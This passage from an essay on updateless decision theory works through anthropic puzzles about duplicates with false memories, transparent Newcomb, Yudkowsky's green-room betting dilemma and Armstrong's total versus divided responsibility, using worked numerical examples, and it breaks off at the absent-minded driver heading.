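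Who causes the loss also matters. In this example, the duplicate loses 30 only if it presses its own button. If the original's press took 30 from the duplicate directly, telling the two apart would not avoid the loss. The original could gain 10 only by causing that loss, so the answer would depend on how much it cared about the duplicate.

### When the choice decides whether the duplicate exists

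Suppose a predictor examines the program and creates a duplicate, with memories identical to the original's, only if she predicts that the program will press the button. A policy of pressing results in a duplicate and a total of −20, while a policy of refraining leaves only the original, with 0. An updateless agent therefore refrains.

But an agent that is sure it will refrain can work out that no duplicate exists, so it must be the original, for which pressing is worth 10. If it changes its mind for that reason, the predictor will have foreseen this and made the duplicate. The agent now has an even chance of being the duplicate, so pressing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, which is a reason to refrain. An agent that settles who it is before choosing will therefore keep switching between pressing and refraining. The updateless agent avoids this loop because it only compares −20 for pressing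 with 0 for refraining.

Chris Leong posed a more dramatic version, the Evil Genie puzzle, in 2018. A genie offers the agent a choice between a perfect life and being pelted with eggs. If the genie predicts that the agent will wish for the perfect life, it creates many duplicates who face the same choice but for whom that wish turns out badly. Someone who chooses the eggs knows he is the original and regrets missing the perfect life, while someone who wishes for the perfect life realises he is almost certainly a duplicate and regrets the wish.

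Suppose the perfect life is worth 100, the eggs are worth −1, and each of 99 duplicates loses 100 by making the wish. The policy of wishing for the perfect life totals 100 − 9,900 = −9,800, and the policy of choosing the eggs totals −1. The regret of the person covered in egg is misleading, because he could have had the perfect life without duplicates only if the genie had been wrong about him. But these totals count the duplicates' losses in full. If the agent cares only about the original, wishing is worth 100 and the eggs are worth −1.

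Slepnev suggested that the same kind of regret can arise without duplicates, predictions or memory loss. An experimenter puts ten selfish people to sleep, wakes one at random and offers him two buttons. If he presses button 1, he gets a mild electric shock and everyone goes home. If he presses button 2, he gets a candy bar, and the experimenter then wakes the other nine and offers them the same buttons. For these nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. None of the ten can tell whether he was the first to wake.

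If a candy bar counts as 1 and a shock as −1, the total is −1 when everyone's policy is to press button 1, and 1 − 9 = −8 when everyone's policy is to press button 2. Slepnev concluded that UDT recommends button 1, although the person who presses it turns out to be the only one who had to choose and the only one who gets a shock. Leong replied that this works only if the ten people decide in the same way, and Slepnev agreed. Ten strangers have no common program to guarantee that they will. If the other nine would press button 1 whatever he does, a selfish person who wakes first does better with button 2.

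### Duplicates that have never shared a memory

Leong also asked about duplicates that use the agent's decision procedure but have had different memories from the moment they began to exist. Why should the agent care about them as much as about itself, when it knows from its own memories that it isn't one of them?

He illustrated the difficulty with 100 rooms. The original is in room 1, and only its choice matters:

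| Option | Original gets | Each of the other 99 gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 0 |
| C | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If Omega predicts A or B, only room 1 is red. If it predicts C, it paints every room red and replaces the duplicates' memories with the original's. Nobody would want to choose C.

Suppose the agent takes account of everyone it could be, given what it sees. If C is not available, someone in a red room must be the original, so a self-interested agent takes A. If C is available, all 100 would remember the same things and see red under C. On one way of deciding who counts, the agent must now include the other 99 even when comparing A with B. A then totals 100 − 990 = −890 and B totals 50, so the agent takes B. Making C available has changed its choice between A and B, even though it was never going to take C.

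Slepnev replied that UDT avoids this problem because the agent starts with its own weights for the people in the experiment instead of deriving them from its observations. If it cares about all 100 equally, it takes B whether or not C is available. If it gives no weight to duplicates with tampered memories, it takes A. If it gives each duplicate a weight w, A is worth 100 − 990w and B is worth 50, so it switches to B when w is above about 0.05.

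His reply removes the inconsistency, but it also means that UDT can't determine who counts. Leong pointed out that the formal definition requires only a utility function over execution histories and doesn't specify how to construct one. Slepnev accepted that the case for UDT is weaker when the duplicates are inexact.

### Who belongs to the group?

Leong took up the same question with Parfit's hitchhiker. He imagined 100 equally likely worlds. In 99 of them the driver predicts perfectly whether the hitchhiker will pay, and in the other she picks up everyone. A hitchhiker who never pays and finds himself in the city must be in that other world. Leong thought this hitchhiker could reasonably care only about that world and keep his money. Slepnev answered that an updateless agent cares about all the versions of itself that it considered possible beforehand, including the 99 the driver leaves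 in the desert.

Slepnev proposed a rule for which agents belong to the same "reference class", a group whose decisions UDT links. Two agents belong together if their goals agree completely or if both descend from the same earlier agent. If one agent belongs with a second and the second with a third, all three belong together. So a duplicate made from the original belongs with it, even if its maker then gives it invented memories. The rule doesn't determine how to weigh the members' welfare, which Slepnev treated as a separate input to the theory.

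Leong objected that the rule might put everyone in one group. Suppose Ann and Ben are strangers. An infinite universe, or one that the agent merely considers possible, could contain a third person who passes through a state exactly like one of Ann's and later a state exactly like one of Ben's. She would link Ann to Ben, although they share no history. Slepnev answered that he meant agents who certainly descend from one actual ancestor, and that he was describing small, well-defined problems rather than an infinite universe.

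Requiring certainty is a problem when memories might be invented. Physicists discuss "Boltzmann brains", which would form by chance out of scattered matter, with false memories. Suppose there is some tiny chance that the agent in counterfactual mugging is a Boltzmann brain that only remembers meeting Omega. It then can't be certain that it shares an ancestor with the agents who really met Omega, so under Slepnev's rule it might have no reason to pay. Slepnev acknowledged that the rule changes abruptly at certainty, but he regarded this as a limit on where UDT applies, and said that an agent facing more than one group needs game theory instead.

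The rule also needs a starting point. Slepnev thought that an agent in real life should probably go back to its beliefs at some fixed moment in the past and "freeze" them into its decisions. He did not know how far back to go, and asked whether an agent's belief that it is human is a starting assumption or something it has learned.

Freezing works well for the button example if the agent goes back to its beliefs from before the duplicate existed, when there was one agent with one set of beliefs. This is harder for the duplicate, because when it tries to go back to what it believed last year, it consults memories of a year it never lived through. It will reach the same starting point as the original only if those memories preserve the original's earlier beliefs, or if the program stores its starting weights separately from its memories. Dai's S stores them separately, since its weights don't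 depend on its input, but people have no such store.

### Seeing a million dollars that isn't there

A predictor's simulation can be a duplicate with false observations. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. Omega, the predictor, puts in the $1,000,000 only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the $1,000,000.

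Taking both boxes looks even more clearly right than in the original problem. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends this choice, arguing that it guarantees an agent in this position $1,000 more. Defending it this way means conceding, as in the original problem, that one-boxers usually end up richer.

Suppose Omega predicts by simulation. Before putting anything in the large box, it runs S on an input that describes a full box and includes all the agent's memories of entering the room. The simulated agent sees a million dollars that doesn't exist. If S returns "take one", Omega fills the real box, and the real agent receives the same input, takes the large box and gets $1,000,000. If S returns "take both", Omega leaves the large box empty, and the real agent sees an empty box, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

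An agent that would take both boxes on seeing them full therefore sees a full box only inside the simulation. Whenever it reasons that the million is already there and that it may as well take the extra $1,000, it is wrong. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* mentions the related possibility that the apparent choice is itself the test that determines what the boxes contain.

Even an agent that reasons causally could take one box for this reason. Taking both boxes gains it $1,000 if it is the real agent, but costs the real agent about $1,000,000 if it is the simulation. So an agent that wants the real one to be rich should take one box if it thinks there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that it is the simulation. An agent that completely trusts what it sees puts that chance at zero and takes both boxes, just as Dr Evil refuses to surrender when he is sure that he isn't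 Dup.

This explanation works only if Omega predicts by running S. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes an Omega that has been right on all 100 observed occasions, but that record doesn't show how it predicts. If it uses a shortcut that never runs S, nobody sees an imaginary million, so an agent who sees the full box can be sure that it is real. UDT still recommends one box, because the prediction depends on the policy. But the agent can no longer justify the choice by supposing that it might be the simulation, so it has to accept the updateless reasoning for its own sake.

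### Duplicates that don't know about the experiment

The false memories of Dr Evil's duplicate are copies of Dr Evil's real ones, since Elga assumes that the Force can copy memories but can't fabricate them from scratch. Dr Evil can therefore trust that his memories accurately record Dr Evil's life, while doubting whether that life was his own. Elga compares this to someone who receives a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be confident that somebody once held such a bear and that it wasn't her.

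This partial trust keeps the example coherent. Dr Evil must believe that there is a duplicate and that the Force never lies, and both beliefs depend on his memories. If someone could have invented those memories too, he might be neither Dr Evil nor Dup, and there might be no Force. A duplicate whose memories were all invented may not know that it is a duplicate or that anyone is experimenting on it.

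A policy still specifies what a duplicate with invented memories does, but it may not be able to protect the duplicate. Suppose an experimenter builds a duplicate that remembers an ordinary morning on which a reliable friend offered it a prize for pressing a button. There is no friend, and the duplicate will lose 30 if it presses. In other worlds the agent has the same memories, the friend is real, and pressing gains the agent 10. If the genuine case has weight 0.9 and the invented one 0.1, pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. The best policy is therefore to press, even though the agent can foresee that the duplicate, if it exists, will lose 30.

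The policy can't make an exception for the duplicate because it receives the same input in both cases. The agent should refrain only if the invented case has a weight above one quarter. Reliable friends are far more common than experimenters who fabricate memories, so a deceived duplicate usually does what would be sensible if its memories were true.

### Where the program ends and the input begins

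So far, the invented memories have changed only the duplicate's input, but they could also change how it reasons or what it wants. Suppose its makers give it a false memory of the original betraying it. If its program still aims at the highest total for both of them, the memory is only more input, and the duplicate may consider the betrayal irrelevant to which button to press. If the memory makes it want the original to suffer, it has a different utility function. On Dai's definition, that makes it a different program, so the original's output doesn't determine what it does.

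The same distinction applies to memories about how to reason. A duplicate might remember a teacher who insisted that losses don't count. This memory is part of the program's input if the program can examine the claim and reject it, but if the memory changes how the program adds up gains and losses, it changes the program itself.

We could say that the resentful duplicate runs the same program as the original if we treated an agent's goals as part of its input. But UDT needs a utility function to decide which policy is best, and two conflicting sets of goals don't provide one. In the extreme case, we could call a computer's processor the program and all the software it runs the input. Every computer with that processor would then run the same program, but a bare processor has no preferences with which to choose a policy. For UDT to choose a policy, the program must include goals that all the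 duplicates share.

A person who remembers a war may weigh risks differently from a duplicate who remembers a peaceful childhood. It is not obvious whether the two have different attitudes or are applying the same attitude to different evidence. If they share the same attitude, one policy could cover them both.

The distinction also matters for safety. An agent that always cooperates with its duplicates may meet an altered copy that looks the same but defects. The first defection would show that the copy is not an exact duplicate with the same input, but the agent might have lost a great deal by then. If the agent tolerates some defection in case it is mistaken, an altered copy that knows the limit can keep its defections just below it.

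### Drawing the line around what the agents know of each other

Nesov argues that the same agent can treat a fact as something its decision procedure already knows or as something its policy must respond to, and that there is no single correct line between the two. The agent should ignore enough facts to coordinate with the other agents, but keep enough to decide with the time and memory it has. The right amount depends on which agents are trying to coordinate.

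He proposes starting from their common knowledge of each other, meaning what each knows, knows that the others know, and so on. From this they can build a joint decision procedure, which he calls an adjudicator. Each gives the adjudicator some influence over its own actions. They don't need to run identical programs, as long as each knows that the others will listen to the adjudicator.

The answer depends on what the original and the duplicate have in common. Dr Evil and Dup have read the same message, which says that both of them are reading it. They have almost everything in common, so an adjudicator can settle the whole decision for both. The original in the red room and the duplicate in the blue room both know the payoffs and what each colour means, so an adjudicator can give them different instructions. The deceived duplicate doesn't know that the original exists. An adjudicator built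 from what those two have in common has no information about the experiment, so it can't tell the duplicate to leave the button alone.

On Nesov's view, whether the same choice covers a duplicate depends more on whether its memories leave it knowing enough about the other agents than on whether they are true. He doesn't explain how to build an adjudicator, and agents that share only part of their knowledge would still have to work out which part they share.

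### How much should an agent forget?

An updateless choice is the one that an agent with less knowledge would make. Nesov describes pure UDT as choosing from maximal ignorance. That would require comparing more policies than any real agent can, so a real agent has to keep some of its knowledge and decide how much to set aside.

He compares this decision to choosing whom to obey. An agent that sets aside part of what it knows is in effect following the policy of a more ignorant agent. Versions of the agent with different memories can coordinate their actions by all following the same ignorant agent. If that agent knows too much, it will share the outlook of only some of them. If it knows too little, it may be unable to calculate a policy, or may not retain a clear enough version of their goals to have any preference.

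Yudkowsky sees less of a problem here. In his view, learning means responding to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. An updateless agent can then learn anything while staying coordinated with its counterfactual selves, so it has no reason to fear information or refuse to learn.

Martín Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn, but argues that the problem is the beliefs it starts with. Before it learns anything, the agent has to decide which of its future actions should depend on which information. Letting an action depend on what it learns helps the agent respond well to circumstances, but can also let others exploit it, as when the researcher with the computer virus blackmails an agent that will pay once it sees the virus. Soto argues that no rule can settle this trade-off independently of the agent's initial beliefs. If those beliefs are badly wrong, the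 agent may commit to ignoring the evidence that would have corrected them.

Two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may choose policies that work badly together. For example, each might commit to holding out for a larger share of a prize because it initially expected the other to give way. Soto accepts that an agent that only wants to maximise expected value by its initial beliefs should be updateless. But he doubts that such agents would do better on average in complicated environments, and he has seen no convincing argument that highly intelligent ones would arrive at compatible beliefs.

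Exact duplicates avoid the conflict Soto describes, because they begin with the same weights and calculate the same policy. Invented memories don't change this if they affect only the input. But suppose the duplicate's makers also alter its initial weights. The original might then give a probability of 0.1 that the friend with the prize is invented, while the duplicate gives 0.4. Although they still have the same goals and method of choosing, the original's best policy for that input is to press the button, and the duplicate's is to refrain, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

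## How much of a joint result should each duplicate count as its own?

Duplicates that share a program, an input and a set of weights all make the same choice, but each still has to value their joint result. In 2009 Yudkowsky described a bet for which the obvious method fails, even though nobody deceives the duplicates or tampers with their memories. In that method, each duplicate multiplies the value of the whole result in each world by the probability of that world, given what the duplicate has seen.

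### The updateless dilemma

In *Outlawing Anthropics* (Yudkowsky, 2009), an experimenter uses an unknown binary digit of pi as a coin toss and makes twenty copies of the agent. On heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to take a bet that pays $1 to each copy in a green room and takes $3 from each copy in a red one. The bet goes ahead only if they all say yes. Every copy cares about all twenty equally.

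| Toss | Green rooms | Red rooms | Result if the bet goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 | 2 | 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 |
| Tails | 2 | 18 | 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 |

Before the experiment, the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so the agent wants its copies to refuse it. A copy that wakes in a green room becomes 90 per cent confident of heads, because green rooms are nine times as common after heads as after tails. SSA and SIA, the two rules for reasoning about which copy one is, agree on this figure because there are twenty copies either way. The bet now seems to be worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60, so the copy accepts. If every copy in a green room reasons like this, the bet goes ahead after both heads and tails, and they lose an average of $20.

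The trouble arises even for an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist, although Yudkowsky first suspected that it came from caring about a varying number of copies. Suppose the bet creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip beforehand, but 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 paperclips for a copy that has seen green.

Yudkowsky took this as an argument that agents will not want their later selves to update on anthropic evidence, which is evidence about which observer one is. An agent that foresaw the green rooms would rewrite itself to ignore them as evidence. He found this kind of argument compelling, but disliked that rejecting anthropic reasoning may force us to conclude that we are Boltzmann brains, chance assemblies of matter with false memories. One reply was that an agent following UDT never concludes that it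 is or isn't a Boltzmann brain, because it is always choosing for both. At most, it notices that most of the good it can do lies near the runs that are not Boltzmann brains.

### Marbles instead of copies

A reader called Psy-Kosh objected, under the heading *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, that the copies are unnecessary. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people agree on a strategy beforehand. The experimenter has one bucket with 18 green marbles and 2 red ones and another with 2 green and 18 red, and tosses a coin to choose between them. Each person draws one marble from the chosen bucket without looking and keeps it. Everyone with a green marble then says whether to accept Yudkowsky's bet, which goes ahead only if they all accept.

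The sums are the same as before. The group should agree to refuse, and someone who draws a green marble then calculates that accepting is worth $5.60. But the evidence is ordinary, and by Bayes's rule anyone who draws a green marble should be 90 per cent confident that the bucket is mostly green. Psy-Kosh argued that if the dilemma showed that we shouldn't update on green rooms, it would also show that we shouldn't update on marbles. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that Psy-Kosh had converted the dilemma into a non-anthropic problem.

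LessWrong readers later debated a version with larger sums. Ten people want to help a charity. A fair coin is tossed, and one of them becomes a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine of them do if it lands tails. Each person learns only whether they are a decider. If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way, and if they disagree it gets nothing.

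Agreeing on "yea" beforehand is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550, so the group should agree on "nay". A person who learns that she is a decider becomes 90 per cent confident of tails and values "yea" at 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910. I don't see a mistake in her 90 per cent, and if that's right, the mistake must be in the dollar amounts she multiplies the probabilities by.

The rule for choosing who answers matters. One contributor to the discussion of Psy-Kosh's comment said there would be no paradox if the experimenter picked one person at random to ask. Suppose the experimenter picks from all twenty, and the bet goes ahead only if that person has a green marble and accepts. Accepting is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $52 = $2.80 in advance and $5.60 once the chosen person sees green, so both figures favour accepting. In Psy-Kosh's problem, by contrast, somebody with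 a green marble always answers, so a bet that everyone would accept goes ahead equally often in the good and bad cases.

### Total and divided responsibility

When Yudkowsky told Nick Bostrom about the dilemma, Bostrom suggested that a copy should count itself as only partly responsible for the result. After heads, 18 copies give the answer together, so each is 1/18 responsible for creating the paperclip. After tails, each of the two is 1/2 responsible for destroying three. A copy that sees green then values the bet at

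0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1 paperclips,

and refuses, as it would have wished beforehand. With the dollar payoffs, the same calculation gives 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2. Yudkowsky reported that his first reaction to the idea was "Ewwww", though he wasn't comfortable with the alternative either.

In *Anthropics* (2012), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong distinguishes total from divided responsibility. Under total responsibility, each duplicate counts the whole result of a linked decision as the consequence of its own choice. Under divided responsibility, it counts one share, so if ten duplicates decide together, each counts a tenth. Armstrong argues that writers on such problems over-emphasise anthropic probabilities and neglect other factors, including whether the duplicates consider themselves linked.

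Armstrong uses the example of a vote to defend divided responsibility, which can seem ad hoc. Ten people must agree unanimously on a policy that benefits them all. Each could claim credit for the whole policy or for a tenth of it. If the rules changed so that each vote brought about a tenth of the policy, a tenth would plainly be the right amount to claim. But if everybody votes the same way regardless, it's hard to see what the new rules change, which suggests that a tenth is also right under the original ones.

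The $5.60 would be correct if each copy in a green room had its own separate bet, with the full payoffs, and its answer settled that bet alone. Accepting would then produce eighteen gains of $12 after heads and two losses of $52 after tails, an average of 0.5 × $216 − 0.5 × $104 = $56. There are ten green rooms on average, so this comes to $5.60 for each. The copy in Yudkowsky's dilemma calculates as if it had its own bet, but there is only one bet, so the calculation counts a single gain of $12 eighteen times.

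Each person's share of the responsibility can be interpreted as the chance that her answer decides the result, if the experimenter picks one person at random from those with green marbles and follows that person's answer. When everyone answers alike, picking one person this way doesn't change the outcome. For someone who draws green, the odds that the bucket is mostly green are 9 to 1. The chance that her answer is the one that counts is 1/18 with that bucket and 1/2 with the other. If she learns that her answer counts, her odds become 9 × 1/18 to 1 × 1/2, which are even, so she values accepting at −$20.

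A causal decision theorist would accept neither way of counting. On CDT, what matters is the difference one answer makes while the others stay fixed. Suppose each other person with a green marble accepts with probability p, independently. One person's acceptance matters only if all the others accept too, and there are 17 others with the mostly green bucket but only one with the other. So accepting is worth

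0.9 × $12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × $52 × p.

If p is 0, accepting gains nothing, so a person who trusts the others to keep the agreement to refuse has no reason to break it. For any p between 0 and about 0.955, accepting loses money. At p = 0.99 it gains $3.96, so CDT also permits a group in which everyone accepts because they expect the others to.

This reasoning is sensible for twenty strangers, but less convincing for deterministic duplicates with the same input. If one duplicate accepts, they all do, so p has no value independent of the answer each is considering.

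### Can anyone tell the rules apart?

Armstrong claimed in a 2014 discussion on LessWrong that an agent using SIA with divided responsibility always makes the same decisions as one using SSA with total responsibility. The incubator, which makes one person on heads and two on tails, is an easy test. Suppose the people it makes all decide alike, care only about a charity, and are offered a single joint bet that costs the charity $4 on heads and gains it g dollars on tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth taking if g is more than 4.

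| Rule | Value of the bet | Accepts if g is above |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, total responsibility | 2/3 × g − 1/3 × $4 | $2 |
| SIA, divided responsibility | 2/3 × g/2 − 1/3 × $4 | $4 |
| SSA, total responsibility | 1/2 × g − 1/2 × $4 | $4 |
| SSA, divided responsibility | 1/2 × g/2 − 1/2 × $4 | $8 |

The two rules with the $4 threshold differ over the probability of heads but never over a bet of this kind. The general reason is short. Suppose world w has probability p_w before anyone wakes, and that n_w duplicates with the same evidence decide together there, with a joint result of U_w. SIA multiplies the weight of each world by n_w, then scales the weights so that they add to 1. Dividing the result by n_w cancels the multiplication, which leaves

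Σ p_w · U_w / N,

where N is the average number of duplicates. SSA leaves each p_w alone, so with total responsibility the value is Σ p_w · U_w. Since N is the same for every option, the two rules rank the options identically, and both rank them as the agent would have done beforehand.

We can usually work out what someone believes from the bets they take. The best arguments for having consistent probabilities, known as "Dutch book" arguments, are that people without them lose money pointlessly. But these arguments give no reason to prefer SIA to SSA if both lead to the same bets. Armstrong counts this among the strongest reasons for thinking that conventional probability is the wrong tool here. On his view, it doesn't matter whether the probability of heads is really a half or a third.

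### Three rooms and a sign

A reader in the 2014 discussion tried to refute the equivalence with an example in which the duplicates see different things. Two fair coin flips determine how many people a machine makes and where it puts them. Each person must choose coupon A or coupon B, and the coupons pay a charity only if everyone made in that world picks the same one.

| Coins | Occupied rooms | Coupon A pays | Coupon B pays |
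|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1, 2 and 3 | $12 | $6 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | $0 | $2.40 |
| Tails, heads | 2 | $0 | $2.40 |
| Tails, tails | 3 | $0 | $2.40 |

Every room has a sign that truthfully rules out one of the other rooms. For example, the sign in Room 1 is equally likely to read "This is not Room 2" or "This is not Room 3".

On SIA, the person reading the sign could be any of six people, three of whom live in the world with two heads, so that world has probability 1/2. The sign doesn't change this. If responsibility is divided among the three people in that world, coupon A is worth 1/2 × 1/3 × $12 = $2.00 and coupon B is worth 1/2 × 1/3 × $6 + 1/2 × $2.40 = $2.20. An agent using SIA with divided responsibility therefore chooses B.

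Suppose an agent uses SSA and the sign rules out Room 2. The reader argued that this eliminates the world in which only Room 2 is occupied. Three equally likely worlds remain, so two heads has probability 1/3. With total responsibility, coupon A is worth 1/3 × $12 = $4.00 and coupon B is worth 1/3 × $6 + 2/3 × $2.40 = $3.60. The agent chooses A, so the two rules seem to lead to different choices after all.

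Armstrong replied that the probability of two heads should be 1/4. Before they open their eyes, SSA gives each of the three people in the two-heads world a probability of 1/12, and gives the lone person in each other world 1/4. The sign then rules out one person in the two-heads world and one of the lone people. This leaves 2/12 for two heads and 2/4 for the other worlds, a ratio of 1 to 3. Coupon A is then worth 1/4 × $12 = $3.00, and coupon B is worth 1/4 × $6 + 3/4 × $2.40 = $3.30. These values are in the same ratio as $2.00 and $2.20, so B is again worth more.

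But the reader pointed out that nobody in the example learns the rules before opening their eyes, and asked why one shouldn't first exclude the people whom the sign rules out and then apply SSA to those who remain. If both procedures are legitimate, SSA gives different answers depending on the order in which the agent takes in the same information. Armstrong agreed. He called this the old reference class problem and said it was why he had favoured SIA when he still thought anthropic probabilities meant anything.

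The figure of 1/3 needs correcting, but the correction doesn't solve SSA's problem. Someone who counts only people who have read "This is not Room 2" should allow for how often that sign appears. If the experimenter picks each room's sign independently, the chance that at least one occupied room out of Rooms 1 and 3 shows it is 3/4 after two heads, when both are occupied, and 1/2 when only one is. The probability of two heads is then 3/7, and coupon A leads by $5.14 to $3.94.

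An updateless agent can ignore this dispute. It starts with a quarter of its weight on each pair of tosses and asks what each policy would pay. Since a policy can give a different answer for each of the three signs, there are eight:

| Policy | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Choose B whatever the sign | $3.30 |
| Choose A whatever the sign | $3.00 |
| Choose A on one sign and B on the other two | $1.58 |
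| Choose A on two signs and B on the third | $1.35 |

The mixed policies do badly because people in the crowded world often pick different coupons and get nothing. An agent that compares whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, therefore chooses B. A UDT1 agent would have to be more careful, because if it expected its runs with the other two signs to choose A, it would compare $3.00 for matching them with $1.35 for choosing B, and choose A.

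### Whom should a duplicate divide by?

The example distinguishes two groups of duplicates that earlier problems treated as one. Some have the same evidence as the agent, including the wording on the sign. Others see a different sign but are still part of the same linked decision, because the charity gets its money only if they all choose alike.

An SIA agent that divides the joint result only by those who share its evidence picks the worse coupon. After two heads, one of the other rooms shows the agent's sign half the time, so the agent counts half of the result in those cases and all of it otherwise, an average share of 3/4. It values coupon A at 1/2 × 3/4 × $12 = $4.50 and coupon B at 1/2 × 3/4 × $6 + 1/2 × $2.40 = $3.45, so it picks A. If it divides by all three participants, it values A at $2.00 and B at $2.20, so it picks B, the better coupon.

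Armstrong's equivalence holds in both cases, provided that SSA uses the same group. The figures of $4.50 and $3.45 are in the same ratio as $5.14 and $3.94, which came from applying SSA only to readers of the same sign. So the two rules lead to the same coupon whenever they count the same people, but it can be the wrong coupon. Another contributor asked Armstrong whether his result holds only if the SSA reference class is exactly the set of agents responsible for the decision. He accepted that the class has to be suitable and that selfish agents need further arrangements. He had meant his report to show that anthropic probabilities are not enough by themselves, not to find the exact conditions for the equivalence.

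Psy-Kosh's problem points the same way. In the charity version, all ten people exist whatever the coin does, and if SSA counts all ten, a decider is 90 per cent confident of tails. With total responsibility she compares $910 for "yea" with $700 for "nay" and makes the mistake the group wanted to avoid. Dividing by ten doesn't help, since $91 is still more than $70. If she divides by the number of people who actually decide, the sums are:

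- "Yea": 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110
- "Nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

She now says "nay". Her expected values of $110 and $140 are one fifth of the $550 and $700 that the group calculated beforehand, because there are five deciders on average.

With total responsibility, SSA can reach the same answer only by restricting its reference class to deciders, which keeps the probability of tails at one half. This is a serious drawback, because a person who has just learned that she belongs to a group of nine or a group of one has ordinary evidence about which it is, and she would do well to use it in a private bet on the coin. With divided responsibility, she can keep the 90 per cent probability of tails and still give the right answer in the vote.

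So if a duplicate divides the joint result, it should divide by the number of copies who take part in the decision. But even this fails if the participants see different things that favour different worlds. Consider a version of Yudkowsky's dilemma in which the bet goes ahead only if all twenty copies accept, in red rooms as well as green. Each copy then divides by twenty. A copy in a green room values the bet at $5.60/20 = $0.28 and accepts. A copy in a red room is 90 per cent confident of tails, so it values the bet at (0.1 × $12 − 0.9 × $52)/20 = −$2.28 and refuses. The bet is still worth −$20 beforehand, and only the refusals from the red rooms prevent that expected loss.

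Dividing the result by the number of participants gives the same answer as the earlier calculation only if the agent's evidence is, on average, equally common among the participants in each of the worlds that have different payoffs. This condition holds in the coupon example, because one participant in three reads any given sign whether or not both coins landed heads. It also holds in the charity example, because all the participants have the same evidence. It fails when all twenty copies vote, because 18 of them see green after heads and 2 after tails. No division by headcount corrects for that difference, so the agent also has to consider what its policy does in the red rooms.

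### Does decision theory need responsibility at all?

The reader who devised the three rooms made a more basic objection: decision theory is about achieving one's goals, not avoiding blame, so he saw no reason for responsibility to come into it. An agent that wants the charity to have $1,000 wants all $1,000, however many people voted for the donation. He also thought Armstrong's equivalence was trivial. The odds that SIA and SSA give to a world differ only because of the number of duplicates. If we may divide each world's utility by any number we like, we can make one rule produce the other's decisions, but we learn nothing about either rule by doing so.

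I think he is right that the division needs a reason. The vote and the random choice of whose answer counts partly supply one, because n duplicates who each counted the whole of one result would together count it n times. That is a point about arithmetic and has no bearing on who deserves credit. A theory that never counted the result more than once would not need the concept.

UDT is such a theory. Dai's utility function rates whole execution histories, and the joint result appears once in each world's history, however many runs of the program helped produce it. In Yudkowsky's dilemma, the two worlds each have a weight of one half, and accepting leads to $12 in one and −$52 in the other. The weighted sum is −$20 both before and after a copy sees green. The calculation doesn't depend on which copy the agent is or what share of the outcome belongs to it. Armstrong describes his anthropic decision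 theory as a version of UDT for such problems. It uses only what every observer can agree on: the probabilities an outsider would give, the utility function, the fact that the copies are identical, and standard decision theory for everything else.

The updateless agent can still act on the 90 per cent when it should. Suppose everyone with a green marble privately guesses which bucket their marble came from, and a charity gains $1 for each correct guess and loses $1 for each wrong one. Guessing "mostly green" is worth 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $2 = $8, and guessing the opposite is worth −$8. The agent therefore guesses the same way as a person who is 90 per cent confident, and for the same reason: most green marbles come from the mostly green bucket. If the payoff depends on a joint answer instead, the world with 18 green marbles counts only once, as does the world with 2.

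*SUDT* sets out a toy decision theory for modelling simple anthropic problems in this way. It starts from the view that UDT gives the obviously correct solution to many of these problems but is somewhat underspecified, and it adds that the only games anyone knows how to solve with UDT are very symmetric. All the problems above are symmetric in the way this requires, since the participants want the same thing and either run the same procedure or can at least agree on one.

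Armstrong himself came close to abandoning responsibility along with anthropic probability. In the 2014 discussion, he wrote that SIA, SSA and every notion of responsibility "fall apart" once an agent considers others who will make the same decision but are distinguishable from it. He added that anthropic probability can't even account for possible worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. *Anthropics* had used responsibility to show that probabilities alone don't determine a decision, and this remains true even if the best theory uses neither responsibility nor anthropic probability.

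*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes that updating on one's situation has failed. It rejects the argument that SIA, or SSA with a broad reference class, must be wrong because it works badly with evidential decision theory. A rule for what to believe may have independent support, and the fault may lie in how the agent turns its beliefs into choices.

The critic of the three rooms also thought that someone about to open her eyes still needs probability to tell what she should expect to see, even if no decision depends on it. Armstrong doubted that this question always has an answer. If an experimenter makes ten copies of him and shows nine of them one picture and the tenth another, should he expect the rare picture with probability 1/10, or 1/2 on the view that identical copies count as one person until they differ? If two identical copies are about to merge, does each have a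 50 per cent chance of dying? The critic replied that a correct theory of personal identity might settle such cases. Armstrong agreed that it might, but saw little need for a theory that would only supply probabilities that don't affect what anyone does.

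## Can an agent that trusts its memories reach the same choices?

An updateless agent doesn't need to work out which of its duplicates it is, but most people would try to, using what they see and remember. An agent that updates on this evidence can sometimes still carry out the plan it would have made beforehand, depending on the combination of probabilities and decision theory it uses. Economists argued about this years before Dai proposed UDT, using a problem in which the duplicates are one man at two points on his drive home.

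### The absent-minded driver

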